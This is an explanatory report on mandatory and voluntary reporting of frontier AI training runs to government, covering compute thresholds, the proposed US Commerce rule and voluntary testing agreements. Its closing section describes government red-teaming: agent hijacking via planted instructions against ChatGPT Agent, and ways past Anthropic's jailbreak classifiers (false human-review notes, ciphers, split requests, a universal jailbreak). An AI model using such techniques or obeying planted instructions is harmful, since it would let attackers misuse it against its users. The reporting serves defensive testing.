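# Mandatory and Voluntary Reporting of Frontier AI Training Runs to Government

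## What governments ask about training runs, and why

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. Since 2023 the United States, the European Union and several US states have sought reports on these runs, by law or by agreement, from the companies that carry them out. Officials want to know when a run takes place, how large it is and what dangers the company expects from the resulting model. People disagree about whether the reports should be compulsory and how many public bodies should request them.

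Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model predicts text from a very large collection, and software adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical values that determine its output) to reduce the errors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing what pretraining produces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good answers and successful actions. The model learns, for example, to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

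Until release, only the developer knows when a run began, what data went into it, how well the model performs, and whether staff already use it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a chart in December 2026 that included three unreleased Claude models, from August, September and November, so the public learned of the August model almost four months late. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the chart, the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, against 179.4 for the company's strongest public model, and Anthropic was already using it internally.

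OpenAI's figures show a similar delay. In November 2026 Pachocki released the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until about February 2026 and by 0.156 a year from then on, roughly seven times as fast. Outsiders could measure the change only in late November, and only because OpenAI had chosen to publish the figures.

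### Facts, test results and judgments

A government might want three kinds of information about a training run. The first is facts about the run, such as its size, dates, location, ownership and security. An inspector could catch misstatements of these by checking the company's invoices and logs. The second is test results, which measure what the model can do and depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. The third is judgments about risk, such as a statement that the model stays below the company's own danger threshold. These rest on the facts, the test results and opinion, and they are hard to disprove when they are vague.

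*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) gives the fullest list of things to report early. It builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Belfield's eight items are below, with how a government could use each and why a company might object.

| Item | Use to a government | Likely objection |
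|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end of training | Testers and cyber defenders can plan their work | Rivals could infer release dates and change their own |
| Expected number of operations | Officials can see whether the run crosses a legal threshold | Rivals could infer costs and performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological sequence data, for example, may point to dangerous skills | Data are a competitive asset, and disclosure might help copyright plaintiffs |
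| Expected capabilities and risk level | Agencies can prepare for an increase in risk | Rivals could infer performance |
| Plan for monitoring the model during training | Officials can check that the company would notice a surprise | Details could reveal weak points to attackers |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster | Officials know who is responsible and what to protect | Rivals could infer costs, and attackers could pick a target |
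| Physical, personnel and cyber security | Agencies can see where a company needs help against theft or sabotage | Full details would help attackers |
| Internal and outside testers, with their time and resources | Officials can later compare the plan with what happened | Little, since companies publish much of this after training |

Most of these items are facts, but the expected risk level is a judgment. Test results are missing because the model does not yet exist. Belfield's most useful point is that the items should be consistent with one another. Developers rely on scaling laws, which are regularities linking a run's inputs to the model's performance, so the dates, number of operations, amount of data and expected capability should be in proportion. An official can therefore use the facts to help check the judgment, and has a reason to ask further questions if the items are out of proportion.

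Belfield also gives a simpler motive, that governments want reassurance that nobody is conducting a secret or unsafe training run on their territory. A government that first learns of a powerful model from a company's blog post can only react, and may do so too harshly.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts information by who should receive it. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, including the design, data and computing resources of current and upcoming runs. Governments, independent experts and any other developer that contributed its own reports would receive information on safeguards and on risks and harms. The risk category includes test results, incidents and near misses. Kolt and colleagues concede that the categories overlap, since a new method of making a model follow its developer's intentions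 is both a safeguard and a trade secret. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors also worked, so the proposal partly reflects a developer's view of what it could accept.

Their appendices show how much detail is needed to interpret a test result. For biological risks, they would have developers report the size and skills of the testing team, the tools it gave the model, and any extra training the model received before the test. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a model failed to help build a weapon because it lacked the ability or because the testers made little effort.

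### Estimating the size of a run

Laws rely most on the size of a training run. Legislators set a compute threshold, which is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, above which a duty applies. The threshold is 10^26 in the reporting rule that the US government proposed in 2024, and 10^25 in the EU AI Act. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends using such thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny, with model tests and risk assessments then deciding what safeguards are appropriate.

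A short formula gives the approximate size of a pretraining run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software divides text. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again, hence six. Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text:

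6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This run is above the 10^25 threshold and just below the 10^26 threshold. The formula leaves out reinforcement learning. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it includes only the parameters in use.

Outsiders who lack these numbers can estimate a run's total operations from the hardware used. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which draws on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, gives the example of a laboratory that discloses a run on 30,000 H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that, the run comes to about 4.7 × 10^25 operations. The 40% is an assumption, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

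Epoch AI says its best class of estimates may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, its middle class by a factor of 10 and its weakest by a factor of 31. For the run of 9 × 10^25, even the best class gives a range from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, so an outsider could not tell whether the run crossed 10^26. An estimate from the middle class would also leave it unclear whether the run crossed the lower threshold. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 models Epoch AI counts as notable have no estimate, many of them among the newest leading models. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was about 9.4 × 10^26.

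Two days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people generally overestimate the computation used to train Claude, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that disclosure had a downside. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the strongest models could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". His statement is therefore not enough for a regulator applying a threshold, who needs the number for each model.

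The disclosure also weakens the case for relying on size alone. According to 机器之心, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. Anthropic has favoured a threshold of 10^25 since June 2026. That would cover more of the strong models, but also many others. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Heim and Koessler had already advised regulators to update their thresholds and combine them with other measures.

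### From a free offer to a legal duty

Reporting is mandatory when a statute, rule or order requires it and sets a penalty for failing to report. It is voluntary when a company may refuse or stop without breaking the law. Voluntary reports come about in different ways.

Reporting arrangements range from voluntary disclosure to legal duties with penalties. OpenAI, for example, publishes loss figures voluntarily and could stop at any time. A public pledge is harder to abandon because others can hold the company to its words, though the words may be vague. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise governments more detailed information "as appropriate". A signed agreement names the other party and usually the terms of access. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, made agreements of this sort with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Some companies may sign because they expect regulation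 if they refuse, or because they fear losing government contracts. Their agreements can have the same wording as those signed without such pressure, so an observer has to look at the circumstances of the signing to tell them apart.

A single practice can move along this range quite quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recounts that Anthropic, which he leads, committed on its own to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with employee-like access. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, then advocated similar steps across the industry. Amodei now wants legislation on the subject.

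A more binding requirement does not guarantee a better report. Pistillo and Stix (2024) compared legal duties, outside pledges and companies' own safety policies in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They found that companies promised considerably more detail about dangerous capabilities in their own policies than the laws or pledges called for. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the law, since the US rule was still a proposal and the European duties had yet to take effect. All three left much of the content of reports undefined, and the information tended to arrive late. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish the accompanying safety document until August.

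### Comparing one arrangement with another

Readers can compare a law in one place with an agreement in another on five measures: how much companies report, how accurate and detailed the reports are, how early they arrive, what they cost, and whether anyone can act on them. An arrangement may do well on some measures and badly on others. McCandlish's statement, for instance, was informative and cost Anthropic something, but it was not specific to one model and came after release.

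Even advocates of reporting disagree about when developers should report. Belfield wants them to provide most information before training starts. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register in which developers would enter a model before public release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. By the time a developer registers a model, it may have been using the model internally for months.

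Belfield argues that the reporting burden is small because a company planning such an expensive undertaking already has all the information on the list. This seems right about collecting the facts, but the burden also includes legal review, delay and the company's exposure if a report leaks or turns out to be wrong. For example, a forecast of capabilities that is harmless in an internal memo can create problems for the company once a regulator can quote it.

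Kolt and colleagues say that to act on reports, a recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, independence, and the legal authority and resources to respond. They doubt that one body would always have all of these, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might be better recipients for reports in their own fields. Pistillo and Stix prefer a single coordinator, an AI safety institute, partly because companies hesitate to share information when they do not know whom to tell.

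### The dispute over compulsion

Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that companies withhold information when disclosure is voluntary. They can point to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to study internal data, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the public version, saying the material could speed up other developers. The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report also differed in tone. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible.

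Both episodes concern what the public saw. METR read the evidence and could publish its main conclusions about risk, so the episodes support confidential reporting to a trusted body better than they support the claim that a company would withhold information from a government. The stronger argument for mandatory reporting is that people who report voluntarily decide what to disclose and when. Pachocki published loss figures while arguing for limits based on loss, and Kaplan published Anthropic's while arguing that such limits have serious drawbacks. The data are valuable, but neither man was answering a regulator's question. McKernon and colleagues add that developers have reasons to avoid registering, including the time it takes and the regulation that may follow, and that without penalties the register's entries may be inaccurate.

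Opponents reply that the threat of a penalty leads engineers who might have talked freely with a government tester to hand the request to lawyers, who disclose only what the law requires. Overlapping requests from several agencies give the company even more reason to write one cautious answer and reuse it. Some supporters of reporting share part of this worry. McKernon and colleagues accept that too frequent or too detailed demands could deter compliance, and that incompatible national registers would duplicate work. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose safety tests may lead some developers to test less rigorously, because a company cannot report results it does not have.

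These arguments are based on incentives, and no published study appears to measure how a reporting duty changes what AI companies disclose. To change the incentives for voluntary reporting, Kolt and colleagues suggest confidentiality, anonymity where feasible, and deposits that companies get back if they take part in good faith. To change them for mandatory reporting, they suggest combining sanctions for false reports with a safe harbour, which would legally protect companies from liability arising from what they disclose.

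## The US federal reporting requirement of 2023 to 2025

The US government first tried to compel reports on large training runs through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. An executive order can bind private companies only where a statute gives the President that power, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for preparing American industry to supply the military. The Commerce Department surveyed AI developers once under the order and then proposed a permanent quarterly reporting system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

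### The order and the first survey

The order required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from two groups. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to describe their training activities, their security measures and who owned the model weights (parameters). They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

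The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse. Because a company cannot be sure before training whether a model will meet the definition, the order used the size of the training run as a proxy.

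The Defense Production Act lets the President demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support the national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Earlier delegations had given this power to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency for export controls and industrial surveys. BIS already used it to survey other industries at the request of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA.

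Because the Act concerns defence, BIS had to connect every question about AI to defence. It did so in the proposed rule published that September (Federal Register, 2024). BIS argued that officials had to know how many companies were making these models because military suppliers would need them. It also said officials needed test results because unreliable models could cause accidents in military equipment, and information about security and dangerous capabilities because hostile actors might disable or manipulate a model, or use one to develop weapons. This reasoning covers most of what a safety regulator would want to ask, but the proposal gave officials no power to stop or delay a training run. BIS expected them to use the answers to decide on investment in the defence industry and on measures against theft and misuse.

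BIS sent its first survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order. Companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop such models had to answer. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes the survey as a pilot. In the proposed rule, BIS confirmed that it had collected information through the survey but did not give the number of companies or any of their answers. The Act forbids BIS to publish such material unless the President determines that withholding it would harm the national defence.

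The proposal's one indirect clue to the survey answers is an estimate BIS made seven months after sending the survey, that "between zero and 15 companies" were over the reporting thresholds. BIS added that the threshold for a training run exceeded all or virtually all models in use, citing Epoch AI's public tracking of large models. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect the companies' answers, or the answers may have left it unsure. Either way, outsiders cannot compare what developers told BIS under compulsion with what they published voluntarily, which would have helped show whether compulsion brings out more information.

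The survey could also have missed developers that BIS had never heard of, because BIS chose whom to ask. The proposed permanent rule would have required companies to come forward themselves, which suits Belfield's aim of ruling out secret runs. Thea Rozman Kendler, the Commerce official in charge, called the plan "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research".

### How the proposed rule would have worked

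The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", defined as American citizens and permanent residents wherever they lived, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. Organisations included universities and research centres as well as businesses. The rule still applied to an American company if it trained its models abroad. A company formed abroad was not covered, even if it rented American hardware, but the hardware's American owner might have had to report the cluster.

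Either of two activities would have triggered a notice:

- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, whose machines are connected at more than 300 gigabits a second.

The networking speed matters because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results, which ordinary servers do too slowly. The machines had to be "transitively connected", meaning that if machine A links to B and B links to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster. Biden's order had set the speed at 100 gigabits a second and counted only machines in a single data centre, so BIS was proposing to change the definition as well as apply it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than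 for other models, and BIS planned a separate survey.

Once a company crossed either threshold, or planned to within six months, it would have entered the following procedure.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company emails a notice of its runs and clusters, including plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| BIS sends detailed questions | None |
| The company answers | 30 days after receiving them |
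| The company completes an answer that BIS finds incomplete | 14 days after BIS points this out |
| The company answers any clarifying questions | 7 days, or longer if BIS agrees |
| A company with nothing further to report confirms this | Every quarter for seven quarters |

The notice would have been short, and most of a company's work would have been answering BIS's questions. These had to cover training activities and their protection, the ownership and protection of the weights, red-team results and the measures taken in response, and other information on safety, reliability or national security. BIS could also add topics. Compared with Belfield's list of things to report early, the required topics include security and ownership but do not expressly mention the training data or the model's expected capabilities, although BIS could have asked about both under the last required topic. The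 required topics were therefore mainly facts and test results, and a company would have had to give its own judgment of the risk only if BIS added a question about it.

BIS promised to treat all reported information as confidential under the Act. It acknowledged that the information would be extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it.

### What counts as a run

Applying the thresholds would have required several decisions that BIS had not yet made. The rule counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, in line with the usual formula for estimating the size of a run. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, but did not specify whether to add successive stages together. If a developer spent 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 5 × 10^25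 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 would be reportable as one run, but neither stage would be reportable as a separate run. The same question arises when a developer resumes pretraining an older model, which a commenter on backslashN's Shortform thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic now do.

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second did not specify a number format. In a common 16-bit format, it corresponds to about 100,000 H100 chips. According to the same commenter, older chips usually run twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, and Nvidia's Rubin chips run 4.4 times as fast. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would thus exceed the threshold in the 8-bit format but not in the 16-bit one.

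A company could also cross one threshold without the other. A cluster of 30,000 H100s is too small to report if its speed is measured in 16-bit operations, but at 40% utilization it completes 10^26 operations in about 96 days. The owner of a very large cluster would have had to report it even if nobody used it for a training run above 10^26 operations.

### Why the rule asked for plans

The reason for the six-month forecast becomes clear from the speed of a large cluster. At full use, one that performs 10^20 operations a second needs a million seconds for a run at the threshold:

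10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real clusters leave much of their capacity unused, for instance while chips wait for data. At 40% utilization, the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If a company starts this run on 1 January, it finishes around 30 January. Under a quarterly duty to report only past activity, BIS would learn of the run on 15 April, eleven weeks after it ended. Even if BIS sent its questions the same day, the answers could arrive as late as 15 May, and by then the company might have tested and released the model. If the company also had to forecast its activity, and was already planning the run in October, it would have to include the run in its 15 October notice. BIS could then have answers by mid-November, nearly seven weeks before the run started.

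The forecast can still miss a run that a company plans and completes between notices. A company that decided on a run on 16 October, began on 1 November and finished at the end of the month would not have to report it until 15 January. On a cluster ten times as large, the same run would take about three days. Developers probably plan their most expensive runs well over two weeks ahead, so this gap matters more for sudden changes of plan, such as scaling up a method that has unexpectedly worked. The forecast also cannot include test results, which do not exist before training. If the company in the January example tested its model in February, BIS would have to wait for the April notice and the follow-up questions to learn the results.

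### What the commenters wanted

BIS invited comments until 11 October 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, asked for annual reports instead of quarterly ones. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) would have accepted annual or semi-annual reports and wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions. Both groups argued that BIS had not justified a quarterly schedule.

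The Chamber and CCIA also disputed BIS's estimate that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. After surveying its members, the Chamber said this was too low because a report would involve the people who manage computing infrastructure, build models, test them and forecast customer demand, as well as the lawyers who advise each of these teams. CCIA wrote that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, but neither group offered its own estimate.

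Given BIS's total, 333 hours is the lowest possible average per company, though the Chamber called it a maximum. If only five companies were over the thresholds, the average would be 1,000 hours. But even ten times the 333 hours would be less than the work of two full-time employees, at companies BIS described as well-resourced. The Chamber's list of teams is a better argument than the dispute over hours, because a report may need a little time from many people who are hard to spare, and a lawyer's review can delay all of them.

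Neither trade group gave evidence on whether a heavy burden makes the reports themselves worse. CCIA came closest when it warned that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly every quarter. That is plausible, but it concerns how well BIS could review the reports, and CCIA did not claim that its members would answer less carefully. Research on official surveys and bank reports is more informative about how people respond to compulsory questions.

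Some of the groups' requests would have been easy for BIS to meet. Both groups asked whether a company must keep reporting a cluster that it has already reported and is still running. The proposal was unclear. The trigger was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, which suggests a single report, but BIS also described reporting as continuing until there were no more additions, updates or changes. CCIA suggested that such a company should only have to confirm that the cluster was still in operation. It also wanted BIS to write a standard questionnaire in open consultation and to adopt consistent guidance for measuring computation, drawing on work by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such guidance could have settled the questions about stages and number formats.

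To keep the reports confidential, both groups wanted BIS to exempt them explicitly from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. CCIA also objected to submission by email. The rule prescribed email only for the notices and let BIS choose a method for the detailed answers, but the objection is still reasonable, because a notice listing a company's training plans for the next six months would be valuable to a rival or a foreign intelligence service.

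Two think tanks raised different concerns. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, wrote for the Center for Data Innovation that compute thresholds might miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, mainly proposed a voluntary channel for reports from individual employees and outside parties, and ad hoc reports between the quarterly dates so that BIS would not miss rapid breakthroughs.

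The voluntary channel would have let BIS check companies' official answers against other accounts. A company's lawyers review its official answer, whereas an engineer or outside tester might mention a problem that the answer left out. The channel would have needed protections for its users, and BIS would have had to separate serious warnings from grievances. IAPS also suggested that BIS might act as a clearing house, sorting reports and passing safety and security information to other bodies. The trade groups wanted tighter control over the information, so to satisfy both sides BIS would have had to decide in advance who would receive which information.

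### A fixed calendar or a report with each release

The trade groups treated frequent reporting only as a burden. They did not compare reporting on a fixed schedule with the other common approach, requiring a report whenever a company releases a model. Companies already tend to test new models before release and publish the results, so lawmakers can easily add a report to that routine.

Release is a bad time to ask for careful work. Developers are hurrying to get ahead of their rivals, and a report due before launch is one more obstacle. Managers will press for it to be finished, and the safety researchers writing it will have less time to investigate anything odd they find. A report due on a fixed date such as 15 July doesn't hold up a product, so researchers can prepare it over several weeks and describe an unresolved problem as unresolved.

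Danger can also begin before release, since someone could steal the model, or it could cause harm inside the company, while it is being used internally. If release triggered the duty to report, a developer would never have to report a model it didn't release, and sufficiently onerous paperwork might even encourage developers to withhold their best models. Reporting on a regular schedule can cover unreleased models as easily as released ones.

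When reports are due on fixed dates, one may arrive after a dangerous model is already in use. Until the next date, officials have to judge the new model from what they know of the previous one. This works tolerably if progress is gradual and companies keep safeguards strong enough for models somewhat better than their current ones. Requiring a report before any internal use would solve this problem, but it would bring back the rush, and companies would resist disclosing unannounced models.

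This is all a prediction about how busy people behave, and nobody appears to have compared the quality of reports under the two systems. OpenAI's three-month delay in publishing the safety document for GPT-4o fits the view that companies put launches ahead of paperwork. But OpenAI had no legal duty to publish it, so the delay is not evidence of how good a document the company would have written under a deadline.

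The argument supports reporting on a regular schedule but doesn't establish how often reports should come. BIS's six-month forecast makes the frequency easier to analyse. The last column below shows how many complete 29-day runs would fit between two notices.

| Schedule | Longest gap between notices | Coverage by six-month forecasts | Runs that fit in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly (BIS) | 92 days | Every date falls within two forecasts | 3 |
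| Semi-annual (CCIA's first option) | 184 days | Every date falls within one forecast | 6 |
| Annual (the Chamber) | 365 days | Half the year falls outside any forecast | 12 |

Semi-annual reports would have halved the number of filings and still covered known plans continuously, but BIS would have been less likely to catch a change of plan. Annual reports would have required twelve-month forecasts, which companies could have made only vaguely. Less frequent reports would also have delayed news of past activity. If the unreleased August model on Kaplan's chart had been over the threshold, a quarterly report would have covered it by 15 October, while an annual report each January would have come three months later. Frequent reports are more useful now than when BIS wrote the rule, because OpenAI's progress in pretraining accelerated sharply in 2026. Semi-annual reports combined with the ad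 hoc reports that IAPS proposed might have addressed much of the industry's complaint while still giving BIS early notice of unexpected developments.

### Revocation

BIS never had to choose between these options because Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The comment period had closed 101 days earlier, and the quarterly reporting requirement had never taken effect. The January 2024 survey therefore remained the only known mandatory data collection under the scheme.

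The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left in place the Defense Production Act and the older order that delegated its powers to the Commerce Department. A later administration could therefore have tried again without new legislation. The scheme was also fragile, because a president could end it with a single order. Companies that had begun to build internal reporting systems had no assurance that they would need them. The government's other channel to developers, the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024, did not depend on the proposed rule.

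### The 10^26 threshold in 2026

BIS predicted that more companies would cross 10^26 operations as the technology advanced, and that updates to the threshold might then limit the number who had to report, which implies raising it. Data from Our World in Data supported the prediction that more companies would cross the threshold. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or more than 18-fold in two years. At that rate, any developer whose largest run exceeded about 5.4 × 10^24 operations in September 2024 would have passed 10^26 by September 2026.

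Some developers probably did. The seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times the threshold. But Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan and McCandlish both put most of the year's Claude models under the threshold, including some that set new performance records. backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that "in many cases they used considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning. The figures therefore cover the stages that BIS would have counted as training, even if it had added them all together.

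Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would not have had to report the runs behind those models. Omaar's warning that a compute threshold could miss high-performing models has proved correct for one of the leading developers. The problem is also likely to grow. The forum commenter who doubted that all Claude models were under the threshold gives a hypothetical example. If Anthropic needed 3 × 10^26 operations for Claude Fable 5.0, and newer methods are about three times as efficient, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10^26. A fixed threshold would then require a report from the first company to reach a given level of capability, but not from companies that reached it later with less compute.

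The rule might still have applied to Anthropic in another way. Its triggers determined which companies had to send a notice, but the questions that followed could cover any of a company's dual-use foundation models, which the rule defined by capability and number of parameters rather than by the size of the run. A single run above 10^26, or one sufficiently large cluster, could therefore have led to questions about smaller models too. However, BIS wrote that the requirements should apply to models meeting the technical conditions, which suggests that it did not intend this. It is also unclear whether a company that rents a cluster has come into "possession" of it, so a developer that rented its hardware and kept every run below the threshold would have had the best chance of not having to report anything.

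Anthropic prefers a threshold of 10^25, which would cover more of these runs. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. The proposal thus seems to go against Anthropic's immediate interest, though the company does not know its rivals' numbers. A lower threshold could also cover some of the open-source projects that Omaar worried about, and BIS's estimate of the burden assumed no more than 15 companies.

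Measuring capability directly would avoid some of these errors, since capability can improve without better pretraining. By Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic wants limits on AI development to take account of what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much they contribute to building their successors. Developers can measure these things only once a model exists. Officials who want to hear about a run before it starts still have to rely on what the company knows in advance, such as the run's planned size, its cost or the hardware the company has reserved.

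## Voluntary testing agreements with the US Commerce Department

About two weeks before BIS published its proposed rule, another Commerce Department agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), secured early access to new models by agreement. NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, announced on 29 August 2024 that its AI Safety Institute had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration kept the agreements and the institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed similar agreements by May 2026.

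### What each side gives

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive a company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the company would also work together on research into how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the company, working with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

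The companies gain expert testing that they would struggle to buy and that filling in a quarterly questionnaire would not have given them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says government testers know about cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said in ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* that tests show whether a system works as intended and help the company stay ahead of criminal misuse.

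The 2026 agreements put more weight on national security. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists among the agreements' aims helping the government understand what the models can do and how the United States compares with other countries. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. NIST also described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. NIST had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan, but did not say which terms had changed.

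The companies signed both rounds of agreements while facing the prospect of regulation. The first round came amid a push for new laws, including a controversial California bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a statement quoted by SC Magazine that it was important for testing to happen "at the national level", which can be read as a preference for a federal agreement over a state law. NIST announced the second round a day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on AI oversight, possibly with government clearance of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies may well have signed for other reasons, and they had presumably been negotiating for some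 time. Still, the agreements are poor evidence of what companies would offer if they faced no prospect of regulation.

### What the testers found

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, roughly two a month since the first agreements. Some were of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not break down the total by company or say how many evaluations took place before release.

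It did report that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a biological weapon will probably get a refusal, which reveals little about whether the model could help. Someone who steals the model or gets around its safeguards may get an answer. Testers therefore need the unprotected version to measure the model's capabilities and the protected version to measure how well the safeguards work.

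The clearest result credited to CAISI alone concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, studied its design and then attacked the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws. At first it thought other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent carries them out. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

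The flaw was serious and was fixed quickly, but CAISI found it after release. Early access helped the team understand the product but did not reveal the problem in time to protect the first users. The case supports continued access to a model more than it supports a single check before launch.

Anthropic gave CAISI and the British institute several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that screens conversations for jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions. Both institutes tested the system on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their public release and kept testing afterwards. They found that an attacker could get past early versions by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or split them into pieces that looked harmless. One of their attacks was a universal jailbreak, a single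 method that works for many requests, and it led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

Anthropic credits these findings to the two institutes together, so CAISI's share is unclear. OpenAI describes each institute's work separately, and the deepest access it describes went to the British institute. That access included models with some safeguards removed, unreleased prototypes of new safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The British testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

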